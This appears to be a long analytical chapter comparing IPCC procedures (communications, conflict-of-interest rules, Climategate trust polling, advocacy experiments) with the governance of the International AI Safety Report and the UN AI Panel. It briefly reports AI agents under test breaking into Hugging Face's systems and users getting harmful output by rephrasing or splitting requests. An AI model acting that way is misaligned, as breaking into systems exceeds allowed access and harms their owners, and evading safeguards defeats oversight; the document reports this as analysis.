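Anyone speaking officially must keep to information from approved reports and avoid statements that people "could" interpret as advocacy. The word "could" makes the rule very strict, because a determined critic could interpret almost any sentence about the dangers of warming as advocacy. In practice, speakers have to guess which interpretations are reasonable.

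The rules leave authors much freer when they speak for themselves. In its plan for carrying out the strategy, the IPCC (2018) encourages them to talk about their expertise and lets them discuss their own research, provided they make clear that they are not representing the IPCC. Suppose a journalist asks an economist on a chapter team whether her country should tax carbon. On behalf of the IPCC, she can describe what the approved report found about the effects of carbon taxes, and she can add, speaking as a professor at her university, that she would vote for one. She may not reveal the next report's findings, because drafts are confidential.

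The plan warns the Chair, Vice-Chairs and co-chairs that people are likely to attribute their remarks to the IPCC in whatever capacity they speak, and asks them to consult the communications manager beforehand if possible. It also advises Bureau members not to write forewords for interest groups' reports in their IPCC role, though they may do so if they inform the manager. A chair who wants to avoid misunderstanding may therefore have to stay silent, even where a disclaimer would be enough for an author.

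The plan also deals with the slow response to the Himalayan glacier error. A small Communications Action Team, with members from every part of the IPCC, decides what to say when the IPCC needs to respond quickly. The team works by consensus, but if its members disagree, the chair can decide.

### Declaring interests

Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and the procedures for applying it that November. The current version, last amended in Sofia (IPCC, 2024), covers the Chair and the rest of the Bureau, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, Review Editors, and the professional staff who support the working groups. It does not cover contributing authors or ordinary reviewers.

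The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. Someone who has argued for nuclear power for twenty years is biased in this sense, and the remedy is to put people with other views on the same team. If she also owns shares in a company that builds reactors, she may have a conflict, because she could gain from the chapter's conclusions. Holding a belief without standing to gain from it personally is not a conflict. The distinction is sensible, since a rule against strong opinions would exclude many of the people who know a subject best, but it means that Pachauri's support for the 350 target would not have counted as a conflict.

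Pachauri's arrangement with TERI is harder to classify because the policy has two definitions of a conflict of interest that do not quite match. One paragraph includes any current interest that could create "an unfair advantage for any person or organization", so TERI's fees from companies would at least need examining. The next paragraph defines a conflict as a case where an individual could secure "a direct and material gain", and KPMG found that Pachauri had gained nothing beyond his salary. He would have had to disclose the fees under either definition, because people must declare anything that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity.

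The disclosure form asks about:

- jobs, consulting and posts with other organisations, including unpaid seats on the boards of advocacy groups
- research funding and help in kind, such as equipment or paid travel
- shares and other investments, except broadly diversified funds that the person does not control
- patents and other intellectual property
- expert testimony for a company or other organisation
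- fees for speaking about the subject of the IPCC work

Only significant, relevant and current interests count. A job application is a current interest, but the thought of applying some day is not. People update their declarations every year.

The working group's Bureau decides whether its authors, Review Editors and support staff have conflicts of interest before they start work. A Conflict of Interest Committee decides for members of the IPCC's Bureau. A person can resolve a conflict by, for example, selling shares or staying out of the relevant decisions. If an author cannot resolve a conflict but has something unique to contribute, the committee can let the author continue, but it must publish the conflict and the reasons for its decision.

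The committee's weakness is its membership. It consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise from UNEP and the WMO. When the IPCC (2016) reviewed the policy, thirteen of the fifteen members were therefore IPCC leaders judging other IPCC leaders. Members must step aside from their own cases and, under the IPCC's (2019) working methods, from those of close professional contacts. But challenges to the committee's rulings go to the Bureau, to which the elected members also belong.

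The forms are confidential, and the Secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Confidentiality probably helps to recruit volunteers, who might not want strangers reading about their investments. But it also means that readers usually have to take the IPCC's word that a chapter's authors have no serious conflicts. The *Sunday Telegraph* could make its accusation partly because there was no public record of Pachauri's interests to check it against, and the present rules would not create one. Publishing a short list of each leader's outside posts and paid work, but not the amounts, would help while revealing little private information.

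### Did the emails lower trust in scientists?

The IAC panel thought the IPCC's poor communications had contributed to a decline in public trust. Russell and colleagues had made a stronger claim, that the release of the emails had reduced confidence in climate science worldwide. Polls taken before and after the release support a more modest conclusion.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) provides the most detailed American evidence. It reports surveys of 2,164 adults in October and November 2008 and another 1,001 between late December 2009 and early January 2010, a few weeks after the emails appeared. Both samples came from a polling company's online panel, which was recruited to represent the whole country.

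| | 2008 | 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists as a source on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| Think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Think humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |

Trust in scientists had clearly fallen, though they remained well ahead of the next most trusted source, television weather reporters, at 56%. But fourteen months separated the first two surveys, and much else had happened in that time. American unemployment had risen from 6.6% to about 10%, and people who fear for their jobs tend to worry less about other things. Newspapers had been writing less about climate change. A Democratic president who promised to act on the climate had replaced a Republican who had resisted it, which may have reassured some voters and antagonised others. The second survey also followed an unusually cold and snowy December. Other pollsters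 had already found in the spring of 2009 that belief in global warming was falling, so the emails cannot have started that decline.

To isolate the effect of the emails, the researchers asked people about them directly. Only 29% had heard of the story, and about a quarter of all adults had followed it at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had made them trust climate scientists less, 43% reported no change and 5% said they trusted them more. So about 13% of American adults, or roughly one in eight, reported losing trust because of the emails.

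Taken at face value, that is more than enough to explain the nine-point fall. But people are poor judges of why they hold an opinion, and someone who had distrusted climate scientists for years could easily say the emails had lowered their trust. The political pattern suggests that many did. Among those following the story, 80% of conservatives reported losing trust, compared with 9% of liberals. A strongly individualistic outlook (roughly, wanting government to leave people alone) predicted the loss better than anything else the researchers measured. The emails probably hardened the views of people who were already doubtful and did less to change anyone else's.

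The other explanations account better for the fall in concern about climate change than for the fall in trust in scientists. A recession gives people a reason to give climate change a lower priority, and a snowstorm may make them doubt that the world is warming, but neither is an obvious reason to trust scientists less. The emails therefore remain a plausible part of the explanation for the fall in trust.

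British polls mostly measured belief rather than trust. Populus, a polling company, interviewed 1,001 adults for the BBC on 3 and 4 February 2010, after the emails and the Himalayan glacier error had been in the news. BBC News' *Climate scepticism 'on the rise', BBC poll shows* (2010) reported that 75% thought the climate was changing, down from 83% in a similar poll the previous November. The proportion who thought climate change was happening and was "now established as largely man-made" fell from 41% to 26%.

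Those are large changes for three months, but the same poll gives a reason to doubt that the scandals caused all of them. PoliticalBetting's *Is the climate issue going to give Dave a headache?* (2010) pointed out that 57% of respondents had heard stories about flaws in climate science. Of these, 16% said they had become more convinced of the risks of climate change, 11% said they had become less convinced, and most said the stories had made no difference. As in the American survey, these are people's own accounts of what influenced them, so they do not rule out an effect. Britain had also just had an unusually cold, snowy winter, which may have affected opinion.

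Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford, thought at the time that climate scientists were "overreacting". In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact on public*, he suggested that cooler recent weather had led some people to doubt that the world was still warming. However, he had not yet measured respect for scientists again, and he relied partly on thirty years of experience to predict that it had not dropped sharply since his last survey.

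How long any damage lasted is harder to establish. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied Google searches for terms such as "global warming hoax". Searches jumped after the emails and the glacier error, then fell back within months. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reported that searches for that phrase were higher in the year before the two events than in the year after. Goldsmith took this to suggest that scepticism had not changed in the long term.

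That goes beyond what search data can show. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* objected that someone who looks up an alleged hoax may want evidence of wrongdoing or a rebuttal. People can also stop searching because they have made up their minds. The searches are good evidence that the public soon lost interest in the scandal, but they reveal little about what people then believed.

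The American surveys suggest that trust stopped falling but did not recover quickly. In May 2011 it was 76%, seven points below its 2008 level and two points above its low, a rise within the margin of error. Belief in global warming had recovered half of its decline. By then the Russell Review, Penn State and several other bodies had cleared the scientists of dishonesty. Their findings may have prevented a further fall in trust, but there is no sign that they restored lost trust. In Britain, YouGov found in 2012 and 2013 that people trusted climate academics and scientists more than other groups to tell the truth about climate change, but without a similar survey from before the emails were released, it is impossible to tell how much trust they had lost.

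### Does advocacy lower trust?

The Climategate scandal was about honesty, so we can learn little from it about whether the public minds a scientist recommending a policy. Researchers have tested that directly by randomly assigning people different statements to read and comparing how they rate the speaker.

In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. In the mildest he only described a research finding. In three others he discussed the dangers of climate change, set out the pros and cons of different policies, or urged people to act without recommending any particular action. In the last two he called for a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal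 power stations or building more nuclear ones.

People rated him as highly credible after every post except the one calling for nuclear power, which lowered his credibility. None of the six posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group. The result for the post about coal suggests that the IAC panel's "can only hurt" does not apply to every scientist and every kind of advocacy.

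With about 200 people reading each post, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), but it could have missed a smaller negative effect. The result for nuclear power is also a reason for caution, because the response seems to have depended on which policy the scientist recommended, and an official who speaks to the whole world cannot easily know in advance which recommendations will offend people.

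Taking sides in party politics is riskier. In *Politicized Scientists*, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg had about 4,000 Americans rate invented academics whose social media posts showed different political leanings. Respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible. The stronger the political message, the more credibility the others lost, especially among people on the opposite side.

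Floyd Zhang studied a political endorsement by an institution rather than an individual. In 2021, Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on how well Covid vaccines worked. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' views of the journal hardly changed, and the endorsement had little effect on participants' views of the candidates.

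These results are fairly consistent. Scientists can often recommend a policy in their own field while losing little trust, but a scientist or journal that supports a party loses the trust of the other party's supporters. In the United States, however, recommending a climate policy is no longer easy to separate from supporting a party. Leiserowitz and colleagues found the public already divided along party lines over climate change in 2010, and a call to phase out coal may now sound partisan to someone who would not have thought so when Kotcher's team ran its experiment.

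People outside the United States also seem fairly accepting of advocacy by scientists. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted in 2022 and 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Of those surveyed, 52% wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought that scientists should not actively advocate specific policies. But respondents may have approved of advocacy in general while imagining scientists who agree with them. The survey did not measure how trust changes when a scientist recommends something the listener dislikes.

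None of this work tested the situation that worried the IAC panel. Kotcher's scientist was one man giving his own opinion in one post, and people rated him immediately. Pachauri chaired a body that had promised governments not to prescribe policy, so when he recommended something, critics could accuse him of breaking a promise as well as of being wrong, and opponents could repeat the remark for years. *Nature* is a closer comparison because it is an institution, but it had made no such promise, and endorsing a presidential candidate is more partisan than supporting a limit on carbon dioxide. The experiments also didn't test AI researchers, whose public reputation is newer and may be easier to change.

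The experiments also questioned the public, whereas the IPCC depends first on its member governments. A Saudi or Indian delegate who hears the chair endorse a target may become harder to persuade at the next approval meeting, even if most voters at home never hear of it. A useful experiment would show government officials and members of the public the same official finding with and without a recommendation from the assessment's chair, then ask how much they trusted the report.

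No one has yet proved that advocacy destroys trust, so the better argument for a chair who stays silent on policy is that the chair is hard to replace. Thousands of climate scientists can call for a carbon tax or a carbon dioxide limit of 350 parts per million, and the evidence suggests that most of them will lose little by it. Only a few people can present the IPCC's findings on behalf of all its member governments, and any of them who starts to campaign makes that job harder for the rest.

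## Running an AI assessment on the IPCC model

Two weeks before governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked those governments to create an "IPCC for AI". In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), they argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was, how fast it was developing and where its greatest risks lay.

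Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a body that, like the IPCC, would regularly assess existing research without doing its own or proposing policies. It would have a broad international membership and focus narrowly on what current AI models could do and how quickly they were improving. It would also take reports from AI companies, a job with no real equivalent at the IPCC. Because companies know much more about their models than outsiders do, Suleyman and Schmidt hoped they would report to the panel even before any law required it.

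Governments elect the IPCC's leaders, agree the outlines of its reports and approve its summaries. Suleyman and Schmidt's 2023 proposal left out this role, although they wrote that their panel would work "in the same way" as the IPCC, with researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Neither of the AI assessments that now exist has an approval meeting, so in this respect both are closer to the proposal than to the IPCC.

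Suleyman and Schmidt also expected that a panel could avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of research and policy, but this would prevent only some of them. A scientist who owns shares in an AI company could gain from a reassuring chapter even if the chapter recommends nothing.

### The AI Safety Report's rules

On 1 February 2024, the UK government published the rules for its AI safety report. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets them out in 33 short paragraphs. Under these rules, reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations".

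Yoshua Bengio, as Chair, has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises him and should meet at least twice during work on each report. If panel members disagree, Bengio and the Secretariat look for a consensus, and he decides if they cannot find one. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

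Governments deleted the income-group graphs from the IPCC summary in Berlin, but they could not have done so under these rules. A nominee who disliked the graphs could have explained why in a footnote, a right that only members of the Expert Advisory Panel have. The rules tell writers to describe disagreements among experts in general, but a writer who thinks a chapter exaggerates a risk has no guaranteed way to record this if the Chair is not persuaded. IPCC Review Editors must make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains.

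The rules on sources are looser than the IPCC's. Authors may use work without peer review because the field moves fast, provided they cite only "high-quality sources". The rules do not define "high-quality" or require authors to label sources that lack peer review. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since AI companies publish much of the evidence about their models. But labels would take little effort and would show readers which findings depend on a company's description of its own product.

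Reports should also be transparent about contributors' interests. The rules do not specify which interests matter, who checks them or where readers can find them. They include no procedure for correcting published errors and do not require anyone to publish reviewers' comments or the authors' replies.

It is also unclear how much of this document still applies. The parts about the Chair, the advisers and dissent covered only the two versions of the first report, published in May 2024 and January 2025. The government said that it should review and update the document before publishing any further reports. By October 2025, four months before the second edition came out, the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) listed only one update, a change to the list of panel members that July, and still presented the principles and procedures as current. A nominee should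 ask whether the right to a dissenting footnote still exists before relying on it.

### The 2026 edition

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of over thirty people wrote it and "jointly had full discretion" over its content under the Chair's leadership. This arrangement sounds more collective than the 2024 rules, although Bengio kept ultimate responsibility. The team promised to make no "specific" policy recommendations, which is easier than staying neutral.

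Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who is known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. A report that both have read carefully is less likely to reflect only one camp's views, though neither had to endorse it.

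Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the draft of the AI Safety Report. They can correct technical mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they have an obvious interest in how the report describes their products. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see what changes an oil company requested and whether they were made. Without such a record, readers of the AI Safety Report cannot tell whether a cautious sentence about a company's safeguards reflects the evidence or the company's comments. Publishing the company reviews would be a good first step, even if individual reviewers stayed anonymous.

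The contributor pages list each writer's affiliation, and none is a major AI developer. This is reassuring, but an affiliation does not reveal consulting fees, research grants or shares, which IPCC authors must declare if they are relevant and significant. The non-profit SaferAI employs one of the chapter leads and is also listed among the civil society reviewers. Its staff may have reviewed chapters other than the one their colleague led, but the IPCC avoids a similar doubt by barring Review Editors from checking material they wrote or reviewed.

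The table of contents lists no appendix for differing views, so any formal dissent would have to be in a footnote. There may be no appendix because nobody objected strongly enough to use the procedure, or because the writers softened the text until nobody needed to. A reader can't tell which without the comments.

The Secretariat consisted of nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Its job is administrative, but under the 2024 rules it also helps recruit the writers, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government, which commissioned the report, and it tests advanced AI models, so the evidence could include its own research. The arrangement gives the writers experienced support at no cost to other countries. It would be easier to defend if the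 published rules explained how staff should handle evidence from their own institutions.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that, after consultation, the team had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because the UN AI Panel would cover broader concerns. A Chair who can set the scope could make this change without negotiating with dozens of governments, but the subjects he drops are then covered only if another body takes them up.

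The list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. That weakens the report's claim to give governments a shared view of the evidence, although many of its writers and advisers work at American universities and research organisations.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's selection process was more formal and more political. The General Assembly required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend forty people. None could be UN employees, and no more than two could come from the same country or employer. Applications were open from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and the UN says candidates from more than 140 countries applied. The nineteen women and twenty-one men the Secretary-General recommended came from universities, companies and civil society.

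Governments had adopted the resolution creating the panel by consensus, but when the list reached the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the related intergovernmental dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

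Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all forty names together, Ukraine could not reject one without opposing the rest. China wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. The European Union stressed independence. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

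Despite American opposition, two of the panel's forty members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are from the United States. Like all the members, they serve in a personal capacity. This does not give the panel the American government's support, but it protects the panel's expertise from changes in a government's position better than the IPCC's rules do, because American scientists now need an observer organisation to nominate them for IPCC work.

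In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, recalls an earlier dispute over the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies, yet four of its members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

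Including company employees is defensible because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and four people cannot outvote the other thirty-six. The employees could still disproportionately influence a small group drafting a technical passage, so the rules for declaring interests and stepping aside matter more than their number.

### How the panel wrote its first report

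The resolution gave the panel a mandate but almost no working procedures. In the IPCC, member governments set the rules for reviewing drafts, managing conflicts and making decisions. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution, so the panel's members had to design their own procedures while writing a report.

The co-chairs described those procedures to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members had formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and ranked the ones they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over the content. Any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. After a meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each working group formed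 an editorial group to settle urgent questions every week. Most members were attending two or three meetings a week.

This open arrangement helps members catch contradictions between chapters. But dividing forty people among seven subjects leaves fewer than six for each, and members appointed for three years can't all be specialists in whatever becomes important next. The AI Safety Report's Chair can recruit new writers for each edition, and the IPCC chose more than 700 authors for its sixth assessment.

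Maria Ressa, one of the co-chairs, told the Assembly that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a passage, and that "dissent stays visible". That may be true inside the panel, but in the report the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) only described the content as a "broad consensus" and expected no member to endorse every point. This statement did not name the dissenters, so readers know that members disagreed but not who disagreed with what.

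Such a disclaimer lets forty people publish quickly without negotiating every sentence. It is less useful than a footnote because it doesn't show how many members rejected a particular finding, so critics can assume that many did and supporters that almost nobody did. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", explaining that the search for agreement had pulled the text towards the centre.

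The panel wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than sixty times online. In describing its process, the panel mentions no formal review by outside experts, and it planned wider consultation afterwards. This is the largest difference from IPCC practice, where experts and governments review drafts for at least 14 weeks. Forty specialists can check one another's work, but they share a deadline and may share blind spots.

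The panel also uses sources that IPCC authors would normally have to leave out. Its references include news stories from Reuters and the *Guardian*, and a post on the technology site Habr about a Russian language model. News stories can be the best evidence that a government has announced a law or a company has released a product, but they are weak evidence of how well an AI system works. A rule on the panel's sources should therefore depend on the claim as well as the kind of source.

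Governments have since asked the panel for more than its mandate allows. In June, China and the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and Brazil and the Philippines also spoke of recommendations. Developing countries once feared recommendations from the IPCC, but the AI panel has members from every region, and many of these countries hope it will support their case for access to technology and money. The European Union instead asked the co-chairs how they would convey an urgent need for action without overstepping the mandate.

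### Members' interests and the panel's donors

Candidates for the panel had to disclose all their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest with their nominations, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution requires donations to the panel to be public but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

As UN "experts on mission", members have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This guards against direct orders but not against indirect pressures, such as a member's wish to keep a job or research grant.

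The July report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the July report gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of interest by individual members. They compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC also keeps its declarations confidential, but it has a committee that can require someone to step aside.

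Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel assesses both companies. A shared donor is not evidence that anyone altered a finding, but the panel could have answered many of the questions about these ties in advance by publishing the size and terms of each gift and a short list of each member's paid work and investments.

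The UN Secretariat might also influence the panel. Its staff help with drafting and logistics, and UN agencies supplied nine rapporteurs for the first report. Several of those agencies run their own AI programmes, and Oweke describes them as competing for mandates and money. The panel's drafting staff therefore report to its members on content, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

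### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Governments, after a scoping meeting | The Chair | The panel, within limits set by the General Assembly |
| Who picks the authors | A working group's Bureau, mostly from nominees | The Chair | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the wording | Governments for the summary; authors for the chapters | The Chair | The panel, by broad consensus |
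| How it records dissent | Annexes for scientific disputes; footnotes for governments' objections | Footnotes or an appendix for the government nominees (2024 rules) | Members can register dissent during drafting; a general disclaimer in the report |
| How people declare interests | Confidential forms and a committee | A general promise of transparency; published affiliations | Disclosure to the UN, with no duty to publish |
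| How it corrects errors | A written procedure since 2011 | No procedure in the 2024 rules | No procedure in the founding resolution |
| How often it reports | Every five to seven years, with special reports between | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs |

The AI bodies gain most from reporting quickly. The UN AI Panel's July report cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the systems could complete tasks roughly three to six times as long by the next annual report, ten months later. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, the increase would be more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate, and much of the report's account of AI's abilities would be useless to a minister.

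Even a year is too long to wait on some subjects, so both bodies also publish between their main reports. Bengio's team issued a "First Key Update" on capabilities and risks in 2025. The UN AI Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as an "advance unedited version", in time for that month's gathering of world leaders.

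Publishing that quickly gives diplomats an assessment while they are still discussing the event, but it leaves little time to find mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise before governments settled the panel's mandate. Working groups would report regularly, update their findings after six months and write special reports on urgent subjects. They would release a preliminary draft of each report so that outsiders could find errors before the final version and ministers who needed the findings sooner could read them.

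Keeping governments out of the wording also saves time, but it means no government has endorsed either AI report. A delegate who dislikes a finding can call it the opinion of Bengio's writers or of forty individuals. The lack of endorsement matters more for findings that depend on judgement, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI, than for findings anyone can test, such as whether a model can write working code.

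Governments cannot edit the UN AI Panel's report, but they still have some power over the panel. They may decide whether to continue its terms of reference at a review during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, a few months before that session begins. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending governments. A longer guaranteed term would have reduced that incentive.

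Giving one Chair the final say over the AI Safety Report makes its text more coherent and makes clear who is responsible for it. But confidence in the report then depends heavily on confidence in Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN AI Panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, senior advisers to the 2026 report, also sit on the UN panel, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the AI Safety Report's synthesis of AI capabilities and risks.

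Sharing people and evidence saves effort and makes the two reports less likely to contradict each other by accident, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Berkeley Earth's agreement with CRU was persuasive because its team had worked separately. A government that wants similar reassurance about an AI finding should look for a group that did not start from the AI Safety Report.

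Error correction would be the easiest gap for both AI bodies to close. Annual reports give them regular chances to fix mistakes, but a wrong number can spread through speeches and draft laws long before the next edition. The IPCC's procedure can take eight months, which would be far too slow here. In a faster version, someone who didn't write the passage could have two weeks to judge a reported error, and any correction would then go on a dated list beside the report. An unedited brief needs such a list from the day it comes out.

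## Testing the AI assessments against the climate cases

A list of corrections would fix wrong numbers, but the IPCC was also criticized for sentences and diagrams that contained no error, and CRU for records that outsiders could not see. The two AI reports published in 2026 contain enough text for critics to look for the same problems.

### Five passages

Bengio and colleagues write near the end of the AI Safety Report that it "is not prescriptive about what should be done", and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a similar promise in the opening pages of its report. Here are five passages to test those promises. The first four come from summaries or conclusions, the parts that busy officials are most likely to read.

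| Passage | Written by | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed (the "evidence dilemma") | Bengio and colleagues | Factual |
| To realise AI's full potential, risks "must be effectively managed" | Bengio and colleagues | Conditional |
| Techniques for managing risk are "improving but insufficient" | Bengio and colleagues | Factual on the surface, with a hidden standard |
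| Gaining AI's full benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance" | UN AI Panel | Conditional, but almost empty |
| "Legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems | UN AI Panel | Prescriptive |

In the first passage, Bengio's team describes two mistakes a government could make, acting too early and waiting too long, and does not say which is worse. The version of the evidence dilemma in the UN panel's summary mentions only the second mistake, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. That may well be true, but the summary needs one more clause to tell ministers about the risks of acting too early.

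The second passage names a means of reaching a goal, although the word "must" makes it sound like an order. The writers support it with a reason that others can check, that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Their own figures give some cause for doubt, since at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week while most risk management was voluntary. Readers should see this evidence next to the claim, even though adoption might have been faster still with better safeguards, or trust might collapse later.

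In the third passage, the writers call the techniques insufficient without stating the standard they applied. A filter that blocks 99 harmful requests out of 100 might be good enough for a homework helper but far too weak for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The writers do better elsewhere, when they report that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A government can compare that fact with its own standard.

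Hardly anyone could disagree with the fourth passage, because if AI did great harm, people would conclude that its governance had not been good. The passage resembles the IPCC's statement, made with very high confidence, that nearly all European regions would suffer "some" effects of climate change. The panel's next sentences are more useful because they name specific investments, such as training and labour-market institutions, and describe what may happen without them.

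Only the fifth passage clearly breaks the rule. It comes from a discussion of how to protect young people from harmful chatbots, in which the panel also argues that banning minors from all generative AI would block beneficial uses and not protect adults. The panel therefore rejects one policy and endorses another. It could instead have written that legal penalties, unlike voluntary promises, would give companies a reason to test for harmful responses, and then described the evidence and the likely costs.

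The panel slips in smaller ways too. It writes that AI agents, which can act with little human oversight, are a change that "demands action". It also suggests that the UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. The suggestion is mild, but the Secretary-General recommended the panel's members, so they should be especially careful about praising his plans.

### A report about risks

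A reader could find no prescriptive sentence in the AI Safety Report and still finish it thinking that governments should slow AI down. The report assesses AI's risks but only acknowledges its benefits. Similarly, a patient can't decide whether to take a drug using only a leaflet on its side effects, even if the leaflet is accurate.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Ireland's representative recorded a dissent from the 2024 interim report, expressing concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". They add that many countries, including poor countries and ambitious ones such as China and France, care as much about missing out on AI as about its dangers.

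A report limited to risks can avoid prescribing policy, but it cannot be neutral in the fuller sense that the 2024 rules promised. The 2026 edition's promise to make no specific recommendations suits such a report better. Widening the scope would slow the work and create more to disagree about. It also would not guarantee less prescriptive writing, since the UN panel set out to balance opportunities and risks and still wrote the more prescriptive sentences.

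The writers could keep the narrow scope and describe the drawbacks of each safeguard for the people who use or build AI. They already do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They explain that these models help researchers with little money and that nobody can recall them after release.

### Evidence that companies hold

CRU relied on some temperature readings it was not free to share, but this mattered little for its main result because Russell's team could rebuild the temperature curve from public archives. Many of the claims in the AI reports could not be reproduced from public data.

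Bengio and colleagues list seven important developments at the front of their report, two of which rest largely on what AI companies disclosed. One is that several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The other is that companies' security analyses indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Outsiders can read what the companies published about these tests and attacks but can't search the companies' logs.

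The UN AI Panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data "that developers choose to share", and that assurances of safety depend largely on the developers' goodwill. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. They also employ many of the people best able to judge the evidence. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* reports that over 70% of people with new AI doctorates were moving to industry by 2022, while fewer than 20% stayed in universities.

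Outside researchers can seldom repeat a company's work. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio's team expects the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Companies also never release some of the most capable models.

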